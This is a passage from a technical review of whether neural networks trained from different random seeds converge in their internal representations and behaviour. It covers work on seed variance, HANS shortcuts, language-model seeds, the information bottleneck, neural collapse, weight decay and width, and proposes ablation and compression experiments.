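When the responses were averaged within each category, the distances between the ten category centres had a consistency of 88% across networks in the last layer. Distances between averages over random groups of images were less consistent, so averaging alone doesn't explain the high score. Distances between images of the same category became less consistent in deeper layers, almost as much as distances in the full set did. Networks from different seeds thus arranged the categories similarly relative to one another, but arranged the images within each category differently.

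This is roughly what the convergence view predicts, because all images in a category have the same label. But the arrangement of images within a category can still matter. All-CNN-C's last layer has one feature map per category, and the network averages each map over all positions to get that category's score. Differences in these maps change the scores unless they cancel in the averaging. Small score changes rarely affect the label of an image near its category's centre, but they can change the label of one near the edge.

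Mehrer and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. They trained ten networks at each of nine levels, from no dropout to 80%. Consistency in the last layer peaked at 64.7%, with 60% dropout during training. Consistency rose to 67.8% when they also applied dropout during testing and averaged the distances over ten passes. Dropout packed images more tightly around the category centres, which were already consistent across networks. At 80% dropout the centres themselves became less consistent, and overall consistency fell again.

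The networks' last layers were highly consistent with one another after the first epoch, but became less so with further training. Consistency was fairly stable from about the 50th of 350 epochs, and each network kept its own arrangement from then on. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that most alignment appears early, and suggests that later training adds differences as well as accuracy.

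### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Mehrer and colleagues didn't test whether these differences affected the networks' behaviour. Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) studied behaviour directly in a conference abstract, *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*. They trained 20 to 60 networks of each design on one of three tasks: recognising objects, recognising digits or judging the orientation of a striped pattern. Networks of the same design differed only in their initial weights and reached similar accuracy on validation data.

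On new images, the networks differed in accuracy, confidence, reaction time and bias towards particular answers, and some were reliably better than others. The average correlation between two networks' image-by-image responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the behaviour measured. These results show that seeds affect behaviour, but the abstract doesn't connect the differences to particular hidden directions.

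Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that variation between seeds is largely harmless in ordinary training. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst seeds were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came almost entirely from happening to suit the images in the first half.

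Jordan explains this with a model in which each image is a biased coin. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of seeds that misclassify image $i$. If a network's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of its error rate on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Real differences in quality between networks would make errors on different images correlated, which would increase the variance. The variance in excess of the formula's prediction, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test images.

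| Training | Test data | Standard deviation of underlying accuracy between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | Same kind of images | 0.52 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | Same kind of images | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Same kind of images | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Sketches of the same objects | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | Same kind of sentences | 0.21 |
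| BERT-large, the same | Same kind of sentences | 2.08 |

He also proved that some variation follows from good calibration. Suppose a task has two answers, and when a fraction $q$ of the seeds answer "yes", "yes" is right with probability $q$. The average error rate on such inputs is $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of a single answer between seeds is half that, $q(1-q)$. If the seeds differ negligibly in overall quality, the variance of their error rate on $n$ test examples is then about the average error rate divided by $2n$. On this account, seeds disagree mainly on inputs whose correct answer is uncertain.

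This is a good argument that choosing among seeds won't improve accuracy on ordinary data, but it doesn't show that the networks behave alike. Jordan's figures imply that $\sum_i\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ is about 210 for the CIFAR-10 test set, so two networks should differ in whether they are right on about 420 of the 10,000 images. Each network misclassifies about 558 images, and the other classifies about 210 of those correctly. The directions that cause these differences therefore affect the output, even though they don't affect average accuracy.

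Fung and colleagues' finding that some networks are reliably better seems to conflict with Jordan's, but both could be right. Jordan found exceptions where seeds did differ in quality, which occurred when training was short or unstable, or when the test data differed from the training data. The last exception is the most important here, because the standard deviation was more than seven times as large on sketches as on ordinary photographs, and Jordan has no explanation for it.

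### Inputs that one network represents identically

Nanda and colleagues' measure of shared invariances tests unfamiliar inputs more systematically. It compares one network's responses to photographs with its responses to artificial images that a second network represents almost identically to those photographs, whereas an ordinary similarity score compares two networks' responses to the same inputs.

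Nanda and colleagues argue that ordinary scores can't measure invariance because they only record responses to given images. Testing whether a network is invariant to a change in an image requires making that change. The measure must also be directional, because a network that gives every input the same representation has all the invariances of any other network, but the other network may not have all of its invariances.

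The differences behind the scores of 0.61 and 0.56 between two ResNet18s, reported earlier, affected behaviour. The two networks gave the same label to only 52% of the generated images in one direction and 35% in the other. They shared most of their invariances in early layers and fewer in later layers. Mehrer and colleagues' consistency scores also fall with depth, although they come from ordinary test images.

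Nanda and colleagues also ran a worst-case version, searching for images that the first network represents almost identically and the second represents as differently as possible. Scores fell below 0.1, even for adversarially trained networks, which score much higher on the standard version. The two networks therefore disagree sharply on some inputs, but this result doesn't show that anyone would encounter such inputs in practice.

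Athanasiadis and colleagues also found only partial agreement between seeds, but their invariance-aware stitching relies on the same kind of artificial images. Determining whether this kind of difference matters in practice requires evidence from natural inputs.

### When a shortcut stops working

The best-known evidence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the 100 BERTs that Ding and colleagues later compared. The runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier.

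On ordinary test sentences, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

The HANS test contains sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This works often enough in the training data for a model to do well with it, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across seeds, where guessing would give 50%, and in another category it ranged from 4% to 76%. Performance was reasonably consistent on most of the test, so the seed mattered mainly where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

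McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many minima that fit the training data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes supporting evidence from Juneja and colleagues, who later analysed the same models. Dividing the models by their success on such pairs gave almost the same two groups as dividing them by the low-loss region their weights occupied. The two kinds of model are therefore distinct solutions rather than noisy versions of one.

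These results are strong evidence that seed-specific directions are not always harmless. The models diverged even though they shared almost all of their starting weights, whereas the networks compared in most seed studies share none.

### Language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning on a small, biased dataset may leave more to chance than training a language model on a large body of text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check this, with language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training text was shuffled and grouped.

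Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was stable across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss spiked. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden activity recovered grammatical and semantic information about equally well for every seed, so the models contained similar information, though they may have arranged it differently.

Agreement on individual questions was weaker. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

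$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. After about 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, kappa settled at around 0.5 and stayed there. With four equally popular answers, this corresponds to giving the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The models are small and do little better than chance on some of the harder tests, so part of the disagreement is probably between guesses.

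Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-word probabilities of five seeds per size from the same collection, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Strictly, these models predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) Similarity did not simply increase during training:

- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token.
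- Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context.
- After that, they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster.

The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. During the third phase, every model was still getting better at predicting the text, so the seeds improved in different ways. At the end, they agreed much more on common tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens, nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than before training.

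This is a difference in trained behaviour on ordinary text. The result of Marconato and colleagues implies that it also appears in how the models' last layers represent texts or tokens, where a language model has few if any irrelevant directions.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement increased with model size, which suggests that larger models would agree more, but the largest they tested had only 410 million parameters. Most evidence on current models concerns later stages of training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) argues that studies of how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals rarely compare those changes with the differences between repeated runs. In one case it cites, the strongest of 146 statistically significant SAE features ranked first in only one of five seeds.

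### Ablating what is left over

None of these results shows which hidden directions produce the differences in behaviour. To find out, one has to change the activity and observe the output, a method called ablation when the change is a removal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this within single networks. They learned an invertible matrix $Q$ that splits a layer's activity $h$ into three blocks:

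$$Qh=(z_A,\,z_B,\,z_{\text{res}}).$$

$Q$ was trained so that a linear readout from $z_A$ alone can solve one task and a readout from $z_B$ alone can solve another. The residual, $z_{\text{res}}$, contains everything else. A block was ablated by setting it to zero at every time step, transforming the activity back with $Q^{-1}$ and letting the network continue.

In recurrent networks that judge the motion or the colour of a display, the results were:

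| Ablated block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

Both tasks scored about 15 points lower in the last row than in the first, which would not have happened if the residual were irrelevant. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual "is not purely nuisance" and that it holds information the two tasks share or that is also in the other blocks. When they separated content from object category in vision models, the residual also retained the most information about artistic style, which neither block had been trained to represent.

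A set of directions can thus be sufficient for a task even though the network also uses others. Any method that finds a sufficient set and treats the rest of the layer as irrelevant may therefore discard directions the network uses.

The 15-point loss probably overstates how much the tasks need the residual. Saha and colleagues kept the original readout, whereas the definition of a task-irrelevant direction allows refitting it. Setting a block to zero at every step can also push a recurrent network into states it never normally reaches. The experiment did not compare seeds, so we don't know whether the residual is the part that varies between them.

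### Tests that would show a direction to be irrelevant

A fair ablation test would replace the activity along the seed-specific directions with its average, refit the readout, and compare outputs on each input, because networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, as Jordan's did. The test should also remove all the directions together. If a layer has the activity $(x_1,x_1)$ and the task is to output $x_1$, removing either unit does no harm after a refit, but after removing both, the readout can't recover $x_1$.

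Patching replaces the activity along a direction with its value for another input, instead of a constant. This keeps each value within its normal range and needs no refitting. In network C, replacing $x_2$ with its value from another input moves the activity along $(2,1)$ and leaves the output at $x_1$, so patching correctly identifies $(2,1)$ as the direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching the second unit alone does change the output. Patching can still mislead if it combines values that never occur together in real data, since later layers may respond oddly to them.

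In the case of the two cues, activity on the training data never varies along the direction $c-d$, so averaging it along that direction or swapping it between training examples changes nothing. Testing whether a network uses that direction requires inputs on which the cues conflict. A broader claim of irrelevance would require repeating the ablation and patching on shifted data, such as sketches or the HANS sentences, and would hold only for the kinds of shift tested.

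McCoy and colleagues' models would suit such an experiment well. They share pretrained weights, so their hidden directions may still correspond closely enough to patch activity from one model straight into another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* stitched pairs of them together without a trained layer. One could look for directions that distinguish the models that succeed on HANS from those that rely on word overlap, and patch only those directions. If they don't matter for the trained task but do affect other behaviour, patching them should change the answers on HANS but not on ordinary sentence pairs.

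## Does compression make independently trained networks converge?

If networks trained from different seeds differ mostly in what the task doesn't need, networks that retain less of it should be more alike. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, use a version of this argument to explain why brains and deep networks resemble each other. They argue that a representation built on unreliable shortcuts needs more and more exceptions as circumstances change, so a system with limited resources does better with a compact description of whatever stays the same. They also mention a rival explanation, that similar images, tasks and architectures are enough to produce the resemblance.

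Whether compression makes networks trained from different random seeds converge depends on the kind of compression. If a layer discards input information that the task doesn't need, the networks have less information to represent differently, but they can still arrange the rest in different ways. Training can also keep a network's weights or activity small, and keeping the weights small can determine the arrangement too. Packing many features into few units should make the networks less alike, because there are many ways to do it.

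### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a formal version of discarding surplus. For an input $X$ and a target $Y$, the best representation $Z$ is the one that minimises

$$I(Z;X)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures all the information the layer retains about the input, the second rewards information that helps predict the target, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between them. When $\beta$ is large, the best representation is minimal and sufficient in the sense defined earlier.

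Two networks can both reach this optimum and still have different representations, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of $Z$, linear or not. Suppose there are four equally common classes, labelled by $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$. One network has the hidden activity $(a,b)$ and another has $(a,ab)$. Both put the four classes at the corners of a square, retain nothing else about the input, and let a linear readout identify every class. But the classes are in a different order around the square, and linear CKA and CCA between the two networks are both 0.5.

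Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training compresses in this sense even though no term in the loss rewards it. They tracked both mutual informations for each layer and described two phases. First, the network quickly reduces its training error. Once the error is small, the randomness of SGD dominates, the weights diffuse, and the layers slowly lose information about the input. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats this account and adds that the layers end up very close to the theoretical optimum.

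In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three claims: that training has these two phases, that the compression phase causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of SGD causes the compression. They found that none of these holds in general. Networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, showed a compression phase as the units saturated, but networks with linear or ReLU units did not. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression phase with gradient descent on the whole training set, which has no sampling noise.

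Part of the difficulty is measuring the information. A layer that maps 4,096 equally likely inputs to 4,096 different activity patterns carries 12 bits about the input, however close together the patterns are. Researchers can get a different number only by adding noise or rounding the activity into bins. When tanh units saturate, many patterns fall into the same outermost bins and the estimate drops, even though every pattern may still be distinct.

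Saxe and colleagues found support for a narrower form of the idea. When they gave networks inputs with separate relevant and irrelevant parts, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. They lost it while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could rise at the same time. Training can therefore remove the kind of information in which networks trained from different seeds might differ, but the result doesn't show that the networks then represent the remaining information in the same way.

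### Neural collapse

Training can also fix how the classes are arranged in a classifier's last hidden layer. This pattern, called neural collapse, can appear when training continues long after the classifier has fitted every training label. All training images of a class then produce nearly the same activity. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, and the readout vectors line up with them. With $K$ equally common classes, the cosine between any two class means is $-1/(K-1)$, so the means of four classes form a regular tetrahedron.

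If each class mean has length $c$, the RSM entry for two images is $c^2$ when they belong to the same class and $-c^2/(K-1)$ when they belong to different classes. The labels therefore determine the RSM except for $c$, so the representations of two fully collapsed networks differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall scale, and linear CKA between them is 1.

The shape matters as much as the vanishing variation. Reordering the corners lowered the score to 0.5 in the example with four classes on a square. Reordering the corners of a tetrahedron can't affect the score, because every reordering is a rotation or a reflection. Nielsen and colleagues shuffled class vectors to build two classifiers with similar outputs and dissimilar last layers. For the same reason, their counterexample can't occur under complete collapse, which needs at least $K-1$ dimensions.

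This agreement is strong but not very informative, because the shared RSM only shows which images have the same label. Any training procedure that collapses will produce it, however the earlier layers separated the classes. The agreement also applies only to the training images. On test images, Mehrer and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds arranged the category centres similarly but the images within a category differently. Those networks had not fully collapsed on new images, because complete collapse would make all the centres equally far apart and leave no pattern of distances to compare.

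### Networks that memorise

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared networks that could discard much of the information in their inputs with networks that could not. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. A network that fits shuffled labels can't ignore what distinguishes one photograph of a cat from another, because the two may have different labels.

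The comparison applied PWCCA to each channel's average activity on the training images. In the early layers, networks trained on true labels were as similar to one another as networks that had memorised shuffled labels. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorising networks, though still clearly different from one another. The memorising networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the networks trained on true labels.

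At the output, however, the memorising networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels agreed. This is expected if fitting the labels forces agreement only at the end of the network. These results don't directly test neural collapse, which concerns the last hidden layer.

The comparison supports the idea that networks agree more when they discard more surplus, but the true and shuffled labels differ in more than how much surplus they leave. True labels follow visible properties of the images, such as the shape of a cat, which all five networks can learn. Shuffled labels follow no such properties, so each network has to learn its own way of telling the images apart. The networks trained on true labels may agree because they could all learn the same properties, whether or not they discarded the rest.

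Morcos and colleagues also compared a layer at different times during a single training run. Many of its canonical directions kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled best by the midpoint stayed stable, while the 100 that had settled least soon became uncorrelated with their earlier versions. They describe the unstable directions as noise unnecessary for high performance. That is a reasonable guess, but they inferred it from the instability rather than by removing those directions.

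### Networks that withstand hostile changes

Adversarial training also makes a network discard information, because it penalises reliance on any feature that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can disrupt. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) asked whether this makes networks with different architectures more alike.

They argued that ordinary comparisons overestimate similarity because features occur together in photographs. If one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, both respond similarly to every picture of a dog. They separated such features by image inversion, altering an image much as Nanda and colleagues did but starting from a picture of a different class from the target. The altered image then contains the target's features only to the extent that the network uses them. A second network that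 relies on other features will therefore represent the altered image differently from the target.

With this test, networks of different architectures were much less similar than earlier work had suggested, but adversarially trained ones were highly similar. In a summary of the work, *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones adds that making one architecture more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, however robust the other was. Nanda and colleagues trained four architectures with two seeds each and found that adversarial training produced high scores on their measure of shared invariances in the last hidden layer, even between different architectures.

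*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the experiment with four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness in every dataset. On ordinary images, it rose clearly only for the full 1,000-class ImageNet. For a 100-class subset and for CIFAR-10, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant trend. The effect on ordinary images therefore depends on the data.

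More robust networks agreed less often about the class of ordinary images, even though the ImageNet networks' last hidden layers became more similar as robustness increased. The layers also became more similar on images where two networks disagreed about the class, and three of the four measures gave slightly higher similarity for these images than for images where the networks agreed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classifier. They replaced each robust network's classifier with a new one trained on the same hidden activity. The new classifiers were less accurate but agreed with each other more than the originals did. One explanation they offer is that later layers stabilize last, so the original classifiers had little time to adapt to a stable representation. Making hidden layers more alike did not by itself make the networks behave more alike.

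Adversarial training is also a poor proxy for discarding task-irrelevant information, because some of the features it suppresses help to classify ordinary images. This is one reason robust networks usually lose accuracy, and it means they converge while solving a somewhat different task. Apart from Nanda and colleagues' pairs, these comparisons were mostly between different architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of the random seed.

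### Weight decay and gradient noise

Keeping weights or activity small has a more definite effect in theory. The task alone doesn't determine how a linear network stretches its relevant directions, but minimising the size of the weights does. Weight decay explicitly penalises large weights by adding $\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ contains all the weights.

SGD adds the penalty on squared gradients described earlier. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive it by asking which loss, followed in infinitely many tiny steps, would bring the weights to the same place as one ordinary step. To first order, the answer is

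$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient averaged over one random batch.

They also report some evidence that this penalty affects real networks. If large steps penalise large gradients, gradients should grow when the step size drops. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, gradients grew at the first of two scheduled reductions in step size. The second reduction had little effect, which they attribute to the step size already being small.

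Weight decay and gradient noise each select a particular arrangement, but not the same one. Take a two-layer linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and whose targets contain random errors of equal variance. If an input direction has variance $v$ and the task's map has strength $s$ there, minimising both penalties together gives a hidden variance proportional to

$$\frac{s\,v}{\sqrt{\gamma+\kappa v}}.$$

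Here $\kappa$ grows with the step size and the errors in the targets, and shrinks with the batch size. In the earlier example of reproducing two inputs with variances 1 and 16, weight decay alone gives the minimum-weight-norm ratio of 1 to 16, and gradient noise alone gives the minimum-representation-norm ratio of 1 to 4. When $\gamma=\kappa$, the ratio is about 1 to 5.5. In each case, two networks trained with the same settings but different seeds would agree, though networks trained with different step sizes might disagree.

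### How the proof for linear networks works

The strongest theoretical result of this kind is the theorem of Ziyin and Chuang introduced earlier, by which gradient noise gives all linear networks the same RSM up to scale. They study a deep linear network inside a larger one,

$$f(x)=M_OW_D\cdots W_1M_Ix.$$

Training changes only the matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$. The fixed invertible matrices $M_I$ and $M_O$ represent the layers before and after. The targets are $y=Kx+\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the map to be learned and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Among all weights that minimise the loss, the theorem concerns those with the smallest average squared gradient, and the proof finds them in four steps:

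1. Change two neighbouring layers without changing the output, by replacing $W_i$ with $e^{\lambda T}W_i$ and $W_{i+1}$ with $W_{i+1}e^{-\lambda T}$. The two layers' share of the penalty becomes $\operatorname{Tr}(e^{-2\lambda T}A)+\operatorname{Tr}(e^{2\lambda T}B)$, where $A$ and $B$ describe the average size and direction of their gradients. For a single unit this is $e^{-2\lambda}a+e^{2\lambda}b$, which has exactly one minimum, at $e^{4\lambda}=a/b$.
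2. At the best solution, no such change can reduce the penalty. Since this holds for every symmetric matrix $T$, the two matrices must be equal, $A=B$.
3. Write each gradient as the product of a backward error signal and an incoming activity. If the random errors are independent of the inputs, the averages separate, and $A=B$ turns into $\mathbb E[hh^\top]\propto\mathbb E[gg^\top]$. Here $h$ is the activity between the two layers and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity. A direction must therefore vary exactly as much as the loss is sensitive to it.
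4. Combine this balance with the fact that the layers' product must equal the learned map. Let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ be the covariances of the inputs and errors, and let $\sqrt{\Sigma_\varepsilon}\,K\sqrt{\Sigma_x}=LSR^\top$ be a singular value decomposition. Up to a constant factor, the only solutions are

$$h=Q\sqrt S\,R^\top\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x,$$

where $Q$ has orthonormal columns and is otherwise arbitrary.

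The RSM doesn't depend on $Q$. Everything else in the formula comes from the data, so the RSM is the same regardless of the seed, depth, width, fixed matrices or position of the layer.

Step 3 also means that the variance along a direction in such a network reflects how much the output depends on that direction, as in the minimum-representation-norm networks described earlier. A direction that has no effect on the output has no variance.

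Ziyin and Chuang show that perfect alignment can fail in several ways. Some don't concern seeds, such as training two networks on differently scaled targets or on data with different extra features, but others do. A network may stop at a saddle point, having learned only the strongest parts of the map. The balanced solution can also be so sharp that SGD can't settle there with ordinary step sizes, because small changes in the weights greatly increase the loss. Step 3 also fails without the independence assumption discussed earlier.

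Hidden layers in real networks clearly differ from one another, whereas the theorem implies that they all match, because the middle layers only rotate the activity. Kornblith and colleagues could nearly always identify corresponding layers across seeds with linear CKA, which would be impossible if all layers were equally similar. Something like the balance might still operate within nonlinear networks. Ziyin and colleagues report that the layers of independently trained six-layer tanh networks align with each other much more closely than with the raw input, but shared progress on the task could also produce this.

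### Step size, weight size and the kind of solution

If the penalties determine which solution a network reaches, changing their strength should change which networks agree. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design but different starting weights and step sizes, then compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five groups that corresponded to step size, although all had reached a similar training loss. Grouping the networks by how well they withstood the deletion of filters gave almost the same groups.

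The step size therefore had a larger effect than the seed in this experiment. But the linear theory can't explain the groups, because in it different step sizes only stretch the same directions by different amounts, and stretching doesn't affect CCA. The groups must differ either nonlinearly or in which directions they contain.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activity back into themselves, provide a more direct test of weight size. Schuessler (2022), in *Initialization choice leads to different solutions in trained RNNs*, reports that the size of the output weights determines which of two kinds of solution a network learns. With small output weights, the activity lines up with the readout, since only strong activity in that direction can produce the required output. With large output weights, weak activity along the readout is enough to produce the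 output, and most of the activity is orthogonal to it. The orthogonal solutions also often differed qualitatively from one another.

This fits the idea that networks can organise their activity in different ways when most of it has no direct effect on the output. But that activity isn't necessarily irrelevant, because a recurrent network may need it to produce the right output later. In Schuessler's theory, the two kinds of solution arise from the need for stable dynamics, and the conclusion doesn't apply to feedforward networks.

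Other work shows that recurrent networks can reach different solutions even when only their random choices differ. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks that have identical settings and produce identical outputs during training but use a handful of qualitatively different mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds that the population producing one rhythm stays largely separate from the others in every run, while other aspects of the solution vary between runs. Researchers call this variation degeneracy, which is the subject of *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) by Huang, Singh and colleagues.

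Agreement can also come from a preference for simple solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains a series of networks on the same task and penalises each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks still solve the task, but they hold information in patterns that change over time rather than in stable states, and they encode the task's variables more nonlinearly. Ordinary training rarely finds these solutions, although some of the later networks do better than ordinary ones under difficult new conditions.

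### Packing features into few units

When a layer has too few units to store all useful features separately, compression can make networks trained from different seeds less similar. They may arrange the same features differently, as described earlier, or keep different features.

Networks trained from different seeds are more likely to keep the same features if some features are clearly more useful than others. Suppose a layer has room for two of four uncorrelated features. If two of them reduce the loss more than the rest, every network should keep those two, and all the networks will agree. If all four are equally useful, each network will keep two at random. Two networks will then share one feature on average, giving an average CCA score of 0.5. Greater pressure to compress can therefore increase or reduce agreement, depending on how much the features differ in usefulness.

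Adding units should relieve the pressure to compress. Morcos and colleagues scaled the width of every layer in their convolutional network by factors from 0.25 to 7 and trained five seeds at each width. Wider networks were more similar to each other and did better on test images. Across widths, the correlation between accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96.

Wider networks may be more compressed in another sense, so less compression may not mean more agreement. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) measure the effective rank of each layer's activity, which is a smoothed count of the directions with appreciable variance. They find that it falls during training and that larger networks end up with more compressed features. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers fell to an effective rank near zero. They didn't compare networks trained from different seeds.

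The effect of width therefore fits two opposite explanations. Wide networks may agree because they don't have to pack their features together, or because their activity collapses onto a few dominant directions shared across seeds. Morcos and colleagues also suggest that a wider network may be more likely to contain a good subnetwork from the start, or that the random differences between networks may average out in the limit of infinite width.

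### Invariance before compression

*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) measured compression and agreement separately during training. The network has a reservoir of 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A trained linear layer reduces their activity to ten dimensions, and a readout uses these to predict the next input. The inputs come from chaotic systems with three underlying variables.

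Rajpal and Goodman varied five settings, among them the strength of the recurrent connections and how quickly activity decays. They trained 100 versions with different settings and asked how much the learned representation $V$ still revealed about those settings $\theta$, compared with the activity $X$ of the reservoir:

$$\Lambda=1-\frac{I(\theta;F(V)\mid\nu)}{I(\theta;F(X)\mid\nu)}.$$

$F(V)$ is the amount of information the representation carries about the three underlying variables, $F(X)$ summarises the reservoir's activity, and $\nu$ is the input sequence and the starting weights. If $\Lambda=1$, $F(V)$ contains no information about the settings.

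This invariance rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, with half of the rise complete by about epoch 8. Much of the rise didn't depend on the task, since $\Lambda$ still reached about 0.85 before levelling off when the targets were scrambled in time or taken from a different sequence. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that image classifiers align early in training is consistent with this.

The separate measure of compression was how much better the whole representation predicts its own future than the individual units do. It fell during the first ten epochs and then rose, but only when the targets were correct. Half of the rise had occurred by about epoch 40. Most of the invariance came earlier, so this kind of compression can't have caused it. It might have contributed to the later gains, which also required correct targets.

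The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of seeds than it appears to be. Rajpal and Goodman used the same four sets of starting weights for every setting, whereas a comparison of seeds would vary the starting weights and keep the settings fixed. $F(V)$ is also a single number for each network and sequence, so two networks that represent different parts of the underlying variables equally well would look the same by this measure. $\Lambda$ can therefore be high even when the networks differ in what they represent.

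### An experiment that would vary compression alone

None of the experiments described here changes the amount of compression while keeping everything else the same. Shuffled labels and adversarial images change what the network has to learn, and step size and width affect the whole course of training. Dittrich and Kinne propose keeping the data and architecture fixed, varying the range of changed conditions during training, and checking whether similarity to the brain rises by more than accuracy can explain. That would test their theory, but it would vary compression only indirectly, through the training conditions.

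A cleaner experiment would begin with one trained teacher network. Every other network would learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs, so that compression could not change the task. The images could be digits on backgrounds that carry no information about the digit. Twenty seeds, say, would each train at several strengths of one intervention on a middle layer:

- a penalty on how accurately a small decoder can recover the background from the layer;
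- a penalty on the layer's squared activity and the next layer's squared weights;
- a reduction in the number of units.

Results would count only at compression strengths where the networks still closely matched the teacher on new images. For the background penalty, a control group would lose the same amount of variance along directions chosen without regard to the background.

The comparison needs to measure the task-relevant directions separately, because the overall score can rise just because task-irrelevant activity shrinks. Suppose two networks have the hidden activities $(s,\alpha p)$ and $(s,\alpha q)$, where $s$ is task-relevant, $p$ and $q$ are task-irrelevant, and all three are uncorrelated with variance 1. Linear CKA between the networks is $1/(1+\alpha^4)$. Halving $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.94, although both networks represent $s$ identically throughout.

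The three interventions should affect measured similarity differently. If the linear theory is a good guide, the background penalty will raise the overall score but not the agreement on relevant directions. The activity penalty should make relevant directions more alike under linear CKA and Procrustes distance, with little effect on CCA, because it fixes how strongly each direction appears. Removing units should eventually lower CCA, as networks trained from different seeds begin to drop or overlap different features. The most interesting outcome would be for the background penalty to increase agreement on the relevant directions, since that would mean the task-irrelevant directions had been influencing how each network represents task-relevant information.

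## Are the shared directions interpretable features?

Interpretability researchers usually want more than a shared subspace. They look for features, which are directions that represent something a person can recognise, such as curves in an image or a turn of phrase in a text, and they hope to find the same features in other networks. Two kinds of experiment provide evidence on whether this is possible, and they are easy to confuse because both vary a random seed.

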